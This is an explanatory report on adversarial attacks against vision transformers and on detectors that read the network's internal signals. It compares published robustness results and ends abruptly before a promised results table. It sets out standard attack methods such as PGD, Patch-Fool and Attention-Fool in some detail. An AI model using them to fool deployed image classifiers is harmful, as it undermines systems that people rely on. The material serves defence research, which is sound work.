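# Detecting adversarial examples in vision transformers: internal-signal detectors compared with input transformation and adversarial training

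## What are adversarial examples, vision transformers and the three kinds of defence?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For an image classifier, the alteration is usually a faint pattern added to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) formally defined the attacker's problem as finding the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, with a perturbation about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

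The early work dealt mostly with convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers (ViTs), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cut the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. ViTs are vulnerable too, and *PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a common attack reduced a standard ViT's accuracy on ImageNet from 79.34% to 4.10%. But a ViT has internal quantities that a convolutional network lacks, which a defender can monitor for signs of an attack.

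### One image through a ViT-B/16

In the name ViT-B/16, "B" stands for the "Base" model size and "16" means that each patch is 16 pixels on a side. The model cuts a 224 × 224 pixel colour image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called the patch embedding. In this model, the embedding also has 768 entries.

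The model then puts one more vector, the CLS token (short for "classification"), at the front of the sequence. Its starting value is learned during training and is the same for every image. The model then adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 vectors, or tokens, because nothing else marks where in the image a patch came from.

The tokens pass through 12 blocks. Each block has a self-attention part, which mixes information between tokens, and a small two-layer network (an MLP), which processes each token separately. In self-attention every token yields a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. Stack these into matrices Q, K and V, and the computation is:

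A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

Here d is the length of a query, which is 64 in ViT-B. The softmax makes the entries in each row of A positive and sum to 1, so row i contains the weight token i gives to each of the 197 tokens. Each block runs twelve of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs. Across the twelve blocks, one image produces 12 × 12 = 144 attention matrices, each 197 × 197.

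Each part of a block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. This addition is the residual connection. With zₗ for the tokens after block l, MSA for multi-head self-attention and LN for a rescaling step (layer normalisation):

z′ₗ = MSA(LN(zₗ₋₁)) + zₗ₋₁

zₗ = MLP(LN(z′ₗ)) + z′ₗ

After the twelfth block, the classification head uses only the CLS token. In a fine-tuned model, the head is a single linear layer that turns the token's 768 numbers into one score, or logit, for each class (1,000 classes in ImageNet, the usual benchmark). Whatever an attack on this kind of ViT does to the patches, it changes the label only if it moves the final CLS vector far enough to give another class the highest logit.

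### What a detector can read

The raw attention matrices are the obvious place to look, but they are hard to interpret in the deeper blocks. By then each token is already a mixture of many patches, so attention to "patch 50" is no longer attention to what was in patch 50 of the image. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixing back to the input. Average the heads in block l to get one matrix Wₗ, blend in the identity matrix I to stand for the residual connection, and multiply through the blocks:

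Âₗ = 0.5Wₗ + 0.5I

Ãₗ = ÂₗÃₗ₋₁, starting from Ã₁ = Â₁

The matrix product adds up every path by which information could travel from an input patch to a later token. The CLS row of the final matrix has one weight for each of the 196 patches. Laid out on the 14 × 14 grid, these weights map where the CLS token's content came from. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) extracts attention from a 12-head ViT in this way.

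The evidence that rollout maps show which inputs matter is mixed. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer language model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They ranked the words by importance by blanking them out one at a time. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this ranking was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, they compared both with input gradients and found almost no correlation for either (0.09 and 0.13).

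Attention rollout ignores the MLPs and the content of the value vectors, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states evolve. It also isn't specific to a class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout estimates what reaches the CLS token regardless of which class the model predicts. These are serious faults in an explanation, but they matter less for detection, where the map only has to look different under attack.

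A detector with access to the model can read:

- the attention matrices, by head and by block
- the CLS row of the rollout matrix
- the CLS vector and the patch vectors after each block
- how any of these change from one block to the next
- the logits, and the class probabilities computed from them

*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) uses the rollout row and the CLS vector. Wu and colleagues feed token features from the encoder into a single linear layer. The model computes nearly all of these signals anyway when it classifies the image, so reading them adds little computation. Some designs do not work with every model. The Swin transformer, for example, restricts attention to local windows, so it has no single 197 × 197 matrix per head.

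### Defining the attack and its budget

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a definition that most of the field would accept. Let g be a classifier that outputs a score gₖ for each class k, and let x be an image that g correctly assigns to class c. Then z is an adversarial example for x if

argmaxₖ gₖ(z) ≠ c and d(x, z) ≤ ε,

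and z is itself a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The distance d and the perturbation budget ε together set what the attacker may do. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. A targeted one needs a particular wrong class.

Three distances are common. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, L2 is the Euclidean distance over all pixel values, and L0 is the number of altered pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of them perfectly measures what people see. Most work on ViTs uses L∞, and L∞ budgets are easiest to compare in pixel steps. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 of the range, or about 0.0039.

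| Budget ε | Decimal | Pixel steps | Share of full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.0157 | 4 | 1.6% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 7.65 | 3% |
| 8/255 | 0.0314 | 8 | 3.1% |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 15.3 | 6% |
| 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 15.9 | 6.3% |

An ε of 0.0625 is about twice 8/255 and four times 4/255. This difference matters when comparing results across papers, and sometimes within one paper. Wu and colleagues use 0.0625 for three of their attacks and 8/255 for a fourth, while Sun and colleagues allow 0.03 on two datasets and 0.06 on a third. The numerical scale also needs checking. Goodfellow and colleagues report ε = 0.007 for their GoogLeNet example, which is one pixel step on that network's input scale but would be nearly two steps on the 0-to-1 scale.

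### The standard attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In training, the gradient shows how to change the weights so as to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and asks how to change the pixels so as to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

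where y is the correct label. Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this would be the best possible L∞ attack. It is not linear, and one large step can overshoot.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

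xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The projection Π clips each pixel value back to within ε of the original. PGD often starts from a random point within this budget. Wu and colleagues run ten steps of 2/255 with ε = 0.0625. Without the projection, a pixel could move 20/255 from its original value, but the projection limits the change to just under 16/255. The repeated steps make the attack stronger. At the same budget, their ViT-B/16 had 39.82% accuracy under FGSM and 4.10% under PGD.

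Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW) looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, rather than working within a fixed budget. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times a penalty that reaches zero once the wrong class outscores all the others. The attack searches for roughly the smallest c that works, because too low a value barely changes the image and too high a value changes it more than necessary.

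The resulting perturbations can be tiny. On one dataset, Sun and colleagues measured a CW perturbation of 1.37 in L2 distance. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, that would change each value by less than one intensity level.

Attacks with the same name can differ in strength. To compare versions of their CW attack, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of search over c, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. Wu and colleagues fixed c at 1 and ran 50 steps, and their ViT-B/16 still classified 50.81% of images correctly. Under Sun and colleagues' CW attack, a ViT of the same size classified 0.16% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. The two figures are not directly comparable because the datasets differ, but a detector's score against CW clearly depends on which version of the attack was used.

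AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, is a fixed ensemble of two improved PGD variants, a minimum-distortion attack called FAB and a query-based attack called Square. It requires no tuning by the user. A transfer attack builds an adversarial example on a source model and then tries it on a different target model, as described in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021). A patch attack, such as the one in *Patch-Fool* (2022), can change the pixels in one or a few patches by any amount but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) found that patches covering 0.5% of the input could reduce a ViT's ImageNet accuracy to as low as 0%.

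### Reject it, alter it, or classify it correctly

The three kinds of defence handle a suspicious image differently. A detector rejects it, and the system either gives no label or passes the image to a person. An input-transformation defence compresses, blurs or reconstructs the image to try to remove the perturbation, then classifies the result. Adversarial training includes attacked images with their correct labels in the classifier's training data. The aim is for the classifier to label a suspicious image correctly without altering it.

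When papers review defences, they more often sort them into two groups than three. Wu and colleagues separate reactive defences, which detect attacks, from proactive ones, which make the model more robust. Sun and colleagues likewise put detection in one group and both adversarial training and image purification in the other. Splitting the second group is useful because adversarial training changes the classifier's weights, while purification can leave them unchanged but usually processes every image, including clean ones.

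The techniques overlap, so this report classifies each defence by what finally happens to the image. Sun and colleagues' method counts as a detector, although it reconstructs parts of each image with a masked autoencoder, a model trained to fill in hidden patches from the visible ones. It uses the reconstruction only to compare the ViT's internal signals on the two versions, and rejects the image if they differ too much.

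### Scoring a defence

A detector gives each image a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose it is tested on 100 clean images and an attacked version of each. If it flags 90 of the attacked images and 5 of the clean ones, its true positive rate (TPR) is 90% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 5%. With a lower threshold, it might flag 97 attacked images but also 20 clean ones.

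The area under the curve (AUC) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Our example has 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs, and if the attacked image scores higher in 9,700 of them, the AUC is 0.97. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. However, AUC includes thresholds nobody would use, such as one that rejects half of all clean images. The TPR at a fixed, low FPR is more useful to an operator. Sun and colleagues set their thresholds for FPRs of 1% and 5%.

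A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial example within the budget. If 10 of our 100 attacked images still get the right label, robust accuracy is 10%. Any measured figure is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy fell by over 10 percentage points for 13 of them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models, now reports accuracy under AutoAttack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

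The score of a combined detector and classifier depends heavily on how rejections are counted. Suppose the detector flags 90 of 100 images. The classifier labelled 82 of those 90 wrongly and 8 correctly, and it labelled 8 of the 10 unflagged images wrongly and 2 correctly. The system scores 92% if every rejection counts as a success, 2% if only a correct label on an accepted image counts, and 20% if only the accepted images are scored.

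The TPR also depends on which attacks are counted. Sun and colleagues score their detector only on successful attacks, where the classifier labelled the original image correctly but the attacked version incorrectly. By that rule, the TPR in the example is 82 out of 90, or 91%.

### What the attacker knows

None of these numbers means much without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence itself, because without one no experiment could show that the defence fails. Goals and capabilities are the target class and the budget. Knowledge needs more care once there is a defence as well as a classifier, and *AuxBlocks* (2019) sets out the combinations in a small table:

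| Attacker | Knows the classifier | Knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | No | No |
| Static | Yes | No |
| Adaptive | Yes | Yes |

The term "white-box" does not distinguish between the last two rows. In Sun and colleagues' main experiments, white-box attackers have the ViT's weights but ignore the detector, so they are static. A separate experiment tests adaptive attackers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, by an attacker who uses that knowledge and is restricted only by the threat model. Against a detector, an adaptive attacker looks for an image that fools the classifier and also keeps the suspicion score low.

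Carlini and colleagues regard success against a static attacker as a bare minimum that does not show how a defence will hold up later. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the enemy knows the system. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, provided the attacker knows how the system draws them. The random masks in Sun and colleagues' detector seem to qualify as such a secret.

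Whether an attacker knows about the defence matters more for detectors and input transformations than for adversarial training. The first two are separate components, so an attacker can know the classifier without knowing about them. Adversarial training builds the defence into the classifier's weights, so there is no separate component to discover. An ordinary PGD attack on an adversarially trained ViT therefore targets the defence directly, while the same attack on a ViT with a detector may not target the detector.

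## Why do small perturbations still fool vision transformers?

An attacker can nudge all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image so that their effects add up. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the classifier's loss by the sum of each value's gradient times its change:

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ) · δᵢ

Under an L∞ budget, the sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its gradient, which is the FGSM perturbation. The loss then rises by ε times the L1 norm of the gradient:

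ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ| = ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

Suppose the mean absolute gradient is 0.001 (a round number for illustration) and ε is 4/255. The rise in loss is 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0157, or about 2.4. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A rise of 2.4 divides that probability by about 11, so a probability of 90% falls to between 8% and 9%.

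Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the loss because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. If every gradient in the example had size 0.001 and each pixel value moved by ε in a random direction, the loss would typically change by about 0.006, nearly 400 times less than if every change raised the loss. A classifier can therefore be accurate on images from a noisy camera and still fail on a fainter pattern that an attacker has chosen.

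Goodfellow and colleagues first made this argument for a linear model and expected vulnerability to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected the rate to √d in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Networks usually start training with weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√d, so d contributions add up to √d. They proved this for fully connected and convolutional networks at the start of training, and in their experiments the growth persisted afterwards unless they regularised strongly. At that rate, moving from 224 × 224 to 384 × 384 images would make the first-order rise in loss 1.7 times as large. The proof does not cover attention layers, although the formula for the rise in loss holds for any differentiable classifier.

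The formula is exact only for vanishingly small perturbations, and researchers disagree about how well it holds at realistic sizes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term dominated in their experiments. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one. Both findings can be true because a function made of many linear pieces may still rise fairly steadily. But PGD fools ViTs much more often than FGSM does, which shows that the loss is far from linear across the whole perturbation budget.

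The argument also doesn't explain why training produces gradients of this size or which image features account for them, and it isn't specific to transformers.

### How far accuracy falls without a defence

The papers behind two detectors, ViTGuard and Protego, measured what happens to ordinary ViTs under attack. For ViTGuard, Sun and colleagues took ViT-Base models pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet, froze the transformer blocks and trained a new classification head for each dataset. The L∞ budget was 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.06 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With 16-pixel patches, the models had these accuracies:

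| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.40% | 85.87% | 85.03% |
| FGSM | 46.71% | 22.29% | 19.68% |
| PGD | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| APGD (self-tuning PGD) | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CW (no fixed budget) | 0.16% | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| Patch-Fool, four patches | 28.96% | 7.14% | 15.09% |
| Attention-Fool, four patches | 25.52% | 5.68% | 13.28% |
| SGM, transferred from a ResNet | 34.10% | 38.30% | 34.23% |
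| TR, transferred from a small ViT | 42.46% | 35.39% | 22.74% |
| SE, transferred from a small ViT | 63.07% | 59.71% | 51.59% |

Under PGD, these classifiers do far worse than guessing, which would get 10% on CIFAR-10.

For Protego, Wu and colleagues attacked three pre-trained models on ImageNet. PGD, FGSM and BIM (PGD without the random start) had a budget of 0.0625, and MIM (an iterative attack with momentum) had 8/255:

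| Attack | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | DeiT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.34% | 75.77% | 72.34% |
| FGSM | 39.82% | 32.69% | 25.90% |
| PGD | 4.10% | 5.06% | 0.86% |
| BIM | 18.24% | 20.55% | 9.34% |
| MIM | 7.17% | 8.30% | 2.68% |
| CW (no fixed budget) | 50.81% | 42.37% | 7.98% |
| Patch-Fool, one patch | 24.61% | 36.89% | 5.11% |

DeiT is a ViT with a training recipe that needs less data, and DeiT-Tiny is a small version of it.

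The Protego budgets need some caution because the reported distances can't confirm the stated ε. For PGD on ViT-B/16, Wu and colleagues report an average L∞ distance of 2.06 between clean and attacked images and an L2 distance of 0.58. On a 0-to-1 scale, no L∞ distance can exceed 1, and on any single scale, the L2 distance can't be smaller than the L∞ distance. The paper must therefore have used some other scale for at least one of them.

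The 4.10% accuracy that remains under PGD also doesn't show resistance to attack, because Wu and colleagues ran only ten steps. When Shao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a ViT-B/16 with a budget of 0.01, less than a sixth of the budget Wu and colleagues used, accuracy was 0.0%.

### Are ViTs more robust than convolutional networks?

In 2021 several groups asked whether ViTs at least resist attacks better than convolutional networks (CNNs), and their headline answers conflicted.

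Shao and colleagues tested publicly available models, which their designers had trained in different ways, on 1,000 ImageNet images. With a perturbation budget of ε = 0.001, AutoAttack left ViT-B/16 with 39.8% accuracy and a ResNet-50 (a standard CNN) with 13.2%. The ViT's advantage shrank quickly as the budget grew, to 5.4% against 0.2% at 0.003, and both models fell to zero at 0.01. The clearest evidence that ViTs are more robust therefore comes from perturbations that an ordinary 8-bit image file could not store, since 0.001 is about a quarter of one pixel step.

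Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such comparisons used large transformers and small CNNs, and trained them differently. They instead compared DeiT-S (about 22 million parameters) with ResNet-50 (about 25 million), training both for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone. Clean accuracy was almost equal, at 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50. Under AutoAttack with ε = 0.001, accuracy fell to 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. With ε = 4/255, both fell to zero.

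Matching size and training data reduced the ViT's lead to about four points, though the optimisers and data augmentation still differed. The lead disappeared only when Bai and colleagues trained both models on attacked images and replaced ResNet-50's usual ReLU activation function with GELU, the smoother one used in the transformer. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, DeiT-S then scored 35.50% and ResNet-50 scored 35.51%, up from 26.41% with ReLU.

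In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) built a much larger benchmark, with 49 architectures, and reached the opposite main conclusion. They trained every model with the same 100-epoch schedule and basic augmentation, but used a different optimiser for transformers, which fail to train with the one used for most CNNs. ViTs and closely related models filled the top five places under AutoAttack. ViT-B/16's worst-case score over several attacks was 22.3% at the smallest budget (0.5/255 for L∞ attacks), 0.06% at the middle one (2/255) and zero at the largest (8/255). This score is one minus the attack success rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the robust accuracies above.

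Using the same training recipe for both architectures can also skew the comparison. Under Tang and colleagues' common settings, ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% clean accuracy, against 76.3% for ResNet-50. With a recipe designed for ViTs, ViT-B/16's clean accuracy rose to 75.1% and its worst-case score fell to 18.7%. Bai and colleagues matched the two models' accuracy but used different recipes, so neither study completely isolates the effect of architecture.

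The ranking in this benchmark also changed with the attack and the perturbation size. ViTs were more robust than ResNets under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM. DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt, another CNN, under PGD at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. Swin, which uses local attention windows, behaved more like a CNN.

The three studies differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. All three found that ordinarily trained ViTs kept some advantage at perturbation budgets below one pixel step but had almost no robustness left by 4/255, half the budget common in defence papers.

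### Which frequencies do the damage

Shao and colleagues traced the ViT's robustness advantage to spatial frequency. Low frequencies in an image are broad shapes and gradual shading, while high frequencies are edges and fine texture. They generated PGD perturbations, kept only the low or the high frequencies of each, and added the filtered perturbation to the image. At ε = 0.01, the low-frequency part reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both architectures, from 75.7% to 55.8% for ViT-B/16 and from 77.6% to 59.0% for ResNet-50. The high-frequency part reduced ViT-B/16 to 33.4% and ResNet-50 to 3.3%. Hybrid models that put convolutional layers in front of the transformer were more accurate on clean images but lost much of this resistance to high-frequency perturbations.

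This experiment filtered the perturbations after the attack, so it shows which part of a standard PGD perturbation hurts each model. It doesn't show what an attacker could do by targeting low frequencies from the start.

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) suspected that the usual attacks had made CNNs look less robust than they were, because those attacks put most of their noise into high frequencies. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). To test their suspicion, they optimised separate attacks on the pixels, the magnitudes and the phases, and compared the attacks at equal image quality.

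The pixel attack was the strongest against ResNets, and the phase attack was the strongest against ViTs and Swin. Restricting the phase attack to high frequencies made it more effective against ResNet-50 than the unrestricted version, but the restricted attack was at its weakest against ViT-B. The unrestricted phase attack put most of its distortion into low frequencies when used against transformers. Once attacks were strong enough to succeed often, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets to changes in pixels but less robust to changes in phase or magnitude.

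The transformers' disadvantage faded once perturbations became very faint, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 45 to 50 decibels. This corresponds to an average (root-mean-square) change of roughly one pixel step. It fits the 2021 studies, where the ViT advantage also appeared mainly below one step. The dispute was therefore partly about which attack and perturbation budget to use. A benchmark made only of pixel-gradient attacks will tend to favour ViTs.

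### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly kept the frequency explanation and dropped the claim that ViTs are generally more robust than CNNs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked both kinds of model and then blurred the attacked images by different amounts. With heavy blur, CNNs classified clean and attacked images about equally badly. As the blur decreased, their accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to around 40%, then fell to zero once the fine detail returned.

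Without any blur, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B all had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Even when only low frequencies remained, ViTs were 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Filtering out fine detail should therefore help a ViT less than a CNN.

The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that early claims of ViT robustness often rested on unfair comparisons between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller CNNs. It describes ViTs as especially vulnerable to phase perturbations but robust to natural variation. On ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that classifiers find hard, ViTs scored 28.1% against 6.5% for comparable CNNs, but results on natural images are weak evidence of how well a model resists deliberate attacks.

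According to the same review, adversarial examples made for CNNs do not easily transfer to ViTs, but Sun and colleagues' measurements suggest that this protection is limited. Their SGM attack, built on a ResNet, cut a ViT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.40% to 34.10%, a larger drop than either attack built on a small ViT caused.

Some evidence still suggests that transformers have an architectural advantage. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) measured how much models rely on different frequency bands and found that ViT-B/16, Swin-B and a third transformer clustered together, using more robust features than CNNs did, although the best CNNs, such as EfficientNet, can reach comparable robustness. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the comparative studies as largely empirical and notes that they don't analyse the role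 of attention in adversarial training. Nobody has yet derived a ViT advantage or disadvantage from the attention mechanism, but two attacks show how attention can fail.

### How a few patches can capture attention

Because the softmax exponentiates the query–key scores, one token can receive almost all of the attention. If all 197 tokens start with equal scores, each gets about 0.5% of the weight. Raising one token's score by 5 gives it 43%, and raising it by 10 gives it 99%. If that token comes from a patch that the attacker controls, the rest of the image contributes almost nothing to the output. By contrast, a convolution in an early layer lets a patch influence only its neighbours.

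*Patch-Fool* exploits this by first running the clean image through the model and selecting the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, summed over all tokens and heads. Over 250 iterations, it then changes that patch's pixels by any amount needed to raise both the classification loss and the attention the patch receives in every layer. When these two goals conflict, the attack removes the part of the attention gradient that works against misclassification.

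On 2,500 ImageNet images, altering one of the 196 patches in each image reduced accuracy to 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50. Altering two patches reduced it to 0.20% and 6.65%, respectively. Under PGD at ε = 0.001, however, DeiT-S was 18.70 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50.

Attention accounts for less of this damage than the attack's design suggests. Most of the effect comes from letting the attacker change one whole patch without limit. DeiT-S still fell to 7.41% accuracy when the patch was chosen at random. On the larger DeiT-B, accuracy under attack was 22.12% without the attention term and 18.95% with it.

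The strength of the perturbation also matters a great deal. When *Patch-Fool* limited the change to each pixel in the patch to 8/255, DeiT-S was more accurate than ResNet-50 (66.83% against 51.16%), but at 128/255 it was less accurate (14.50% against 24.64%). Spreading the changes out also favoured the ViT. With 0.5% of the pixels altered, DeiT-S was much less accurate than ResNet-50 when those pixels were all in one patch (7.89% against 24.00%), but slightly more accurate when they could be anywhere (3.57% against 0.16%).

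Attention-Fool, the attack in *Give Me Your Attention*, is based on a reason why ordinary attacks might miss this weakness. A pixel can affect the output of self-attention through the values, which the layer averages, or through the weights of that average. The gradient through the weights passes through the softmax, where an attention weight a changes with its own score at a rate of a(1 − a). This rate is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when a is 0.99. Across several trained ViTs, the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, so PGD behaves almost as though the attention weights were fixed.

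Attention-Fool avoids the softmax by working on the scores that go into it. For a patch whose token has index i*, one head's loss is the average score that all n queries give to that token's key:

L = (1/n) Σⱼ Bⱼᵢ*, where B = QKᵀ / √d

The attack combines this loss across all heads and layers, with extra weight on the heads where it is already succeeding, and adds the result to the usual classification loss. A variant uses only the CLS token's query. The attack works because queries in trained transformers tend to cluster far from the keys, so moving one key towards that cluster makes that key the best match for nearly every query.

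On 1,000 ImageNet images, with a 16 × 16 patch in the top left corner, accuracy fell as follows:

| Attack on the corner patch | ViT-B | DeiT-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 13.5% | 36.0% | 55.1% |
| PGD with momentum | 3.1% | 16.8% | 49.0% |
| PGD with momentum and CLS attention loss | 0.1% | 13.1% | – |

Adding momentum, a standard improvement to PGD, lowered accuracy more than adding the attention loss did. The attention loss had a larger effect on a ViT-B with 384 × 384 inputs, where the patch covers only 0.17% of the image. It cut that model's accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9%.

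The comparison with ResNet-50 is also somewhat lopsided, because no attack here targets a weakness specific to CNNs and, as the paper acknowledges, a patch in the centre might hurt a CNN more. Bai and colleagues got the opposite ranking with a texture-based patch attack that doesn't use attention. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy, while ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. When the team trained ResNet-50 with two of the transformer's augmentation methods, one of which pastes pieces of other images into the training images, its accuracy under attack rose to 52.4%, above that of DeiT-S.

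An attack can succeed without redirecting attention, though attacks that do redirect it should be visible in the attention maps. *Patch-Fool* compared the attention maps of DeiT-S on clean and attacked images. The paper's own attack changed the maps markedly, while 20-step PGD at ε = 0.003 left them nearly the same in every layer. That perturbation limit is less than one step in 8-bit pixel value, and the detector papers use limits 10 to 20 times larger, which may change the maps more.

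An attacker can also manipulate a model's internal representations directly. In experiments on medical images, *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) used gradient-based optimisation to make unnoticeable changes to one image until its ViT representation matched that of a very different image. A detector that checks whether representations look normal would have trouble flagging the altered image, because its representation matches that of a genuine one.

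## Do attacks leave traces inside the network that a trained detector can read?

An attack can change a ViT's answer only by moving the final CLS vector, so every successful attack alters the network's internal state. The change is hard to detect because the detector has no clean version of the image for comparison. It has to tell the attacked image apart from other, clean images, which already differ a great deal from each other.

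Two papers on ViTs reached nearly opposite results. In *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers*, Lemarchant, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the input, the internal activations and the output, and found that the internal measures barely separated clean from attacked images. Wu and colleagues built their detector, Protego, by training a single linear layer on encoder features, and reported almost perfect separation.

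### Four measures of an attack

Lemarchant and colleagues ran clean and attacked versions of 10,000 ImageNet images through five models and compared four measures. Three of the models were plain ViTs and two were T2T-ViTs, a variant that builds its tokens by merging neighbouring patches in stages.

The frequency ratio needs only the image. A discrete cosine transform (DCT) describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, with coarse patterns at low indices (i, j) and fine ones at high indices. The ratio divides the energy above a cut-off φ by the energy below it:

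FR(x) = Σ DCTᵢⱼ(x) over i + j ≥ φ, divided by Σ DCTᵢⱼ(x) over i + j < φ

The posterior entropy needs only the class probabilities fₖ(x):

PH(x) = −Σₖ fₖ(x) log fₖ(x)

The entropy of the predicted class probabilities, measured in nats, is zero when one class has all the probability and about 6.9 when 1,000 classes share it equally. An attack that barely pushes an image over the boundary between two classes should raise this entropy.

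The attention distance measures how far a head looks across the image. If Aᵢⱼ is the attention from patch i to patch j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance in pixels between their centres, then

AD(x) = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(x) · dᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(x)

A head that attends mostly to neighbouring patches has a low attention distance. ViT-S/16, a smaller model than ViT-B/16, has 12 blocks of 6 heads, so each image yields 72 distances. Lemarchant and colleagues reduced these to a single number by summing the absolute differences between each distance and its average over clean images.

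Layer similarity uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two layers treat the same images as alike. Stack one layer's activations for m images into a matrix H. The product K = HHᵀ then has one similarity for each pair of images. After centring,

CKAᵢⱼ = HSIC(Kᵢ, Kⱼ) / √(HSIC(Kᵢ, Kᵢ) · HSIC(Kⱼ, Kⱼ))

where HSIC multiplies the matching entries of two such matrices and adds up the products. A value of 1 means that both layers have the same pattern of similarities. The score for an attack is the total absolute change in CKA over all pairs of layers. CKA can't score a single image, so the team used batches of four, which makes it awkward for a detector that has to judge images one at a time.

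For each measure, they made a histogram of clean images and one of attacked images, each with 100 bins, and calculated the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

BC = Σᵢ √(hᵢ h′ᵢ)

Here hᵢ and h′ᵢ are the shares of clean and attacked images in bin i. The coefficient is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if no bin contains both clean and attacked images.

### Small perturbations left almost no mark

These are the results for ViT-S/16, which classified 81.38% of clean images correctly. The overlaps are for the attention head and the layer that reacted most:

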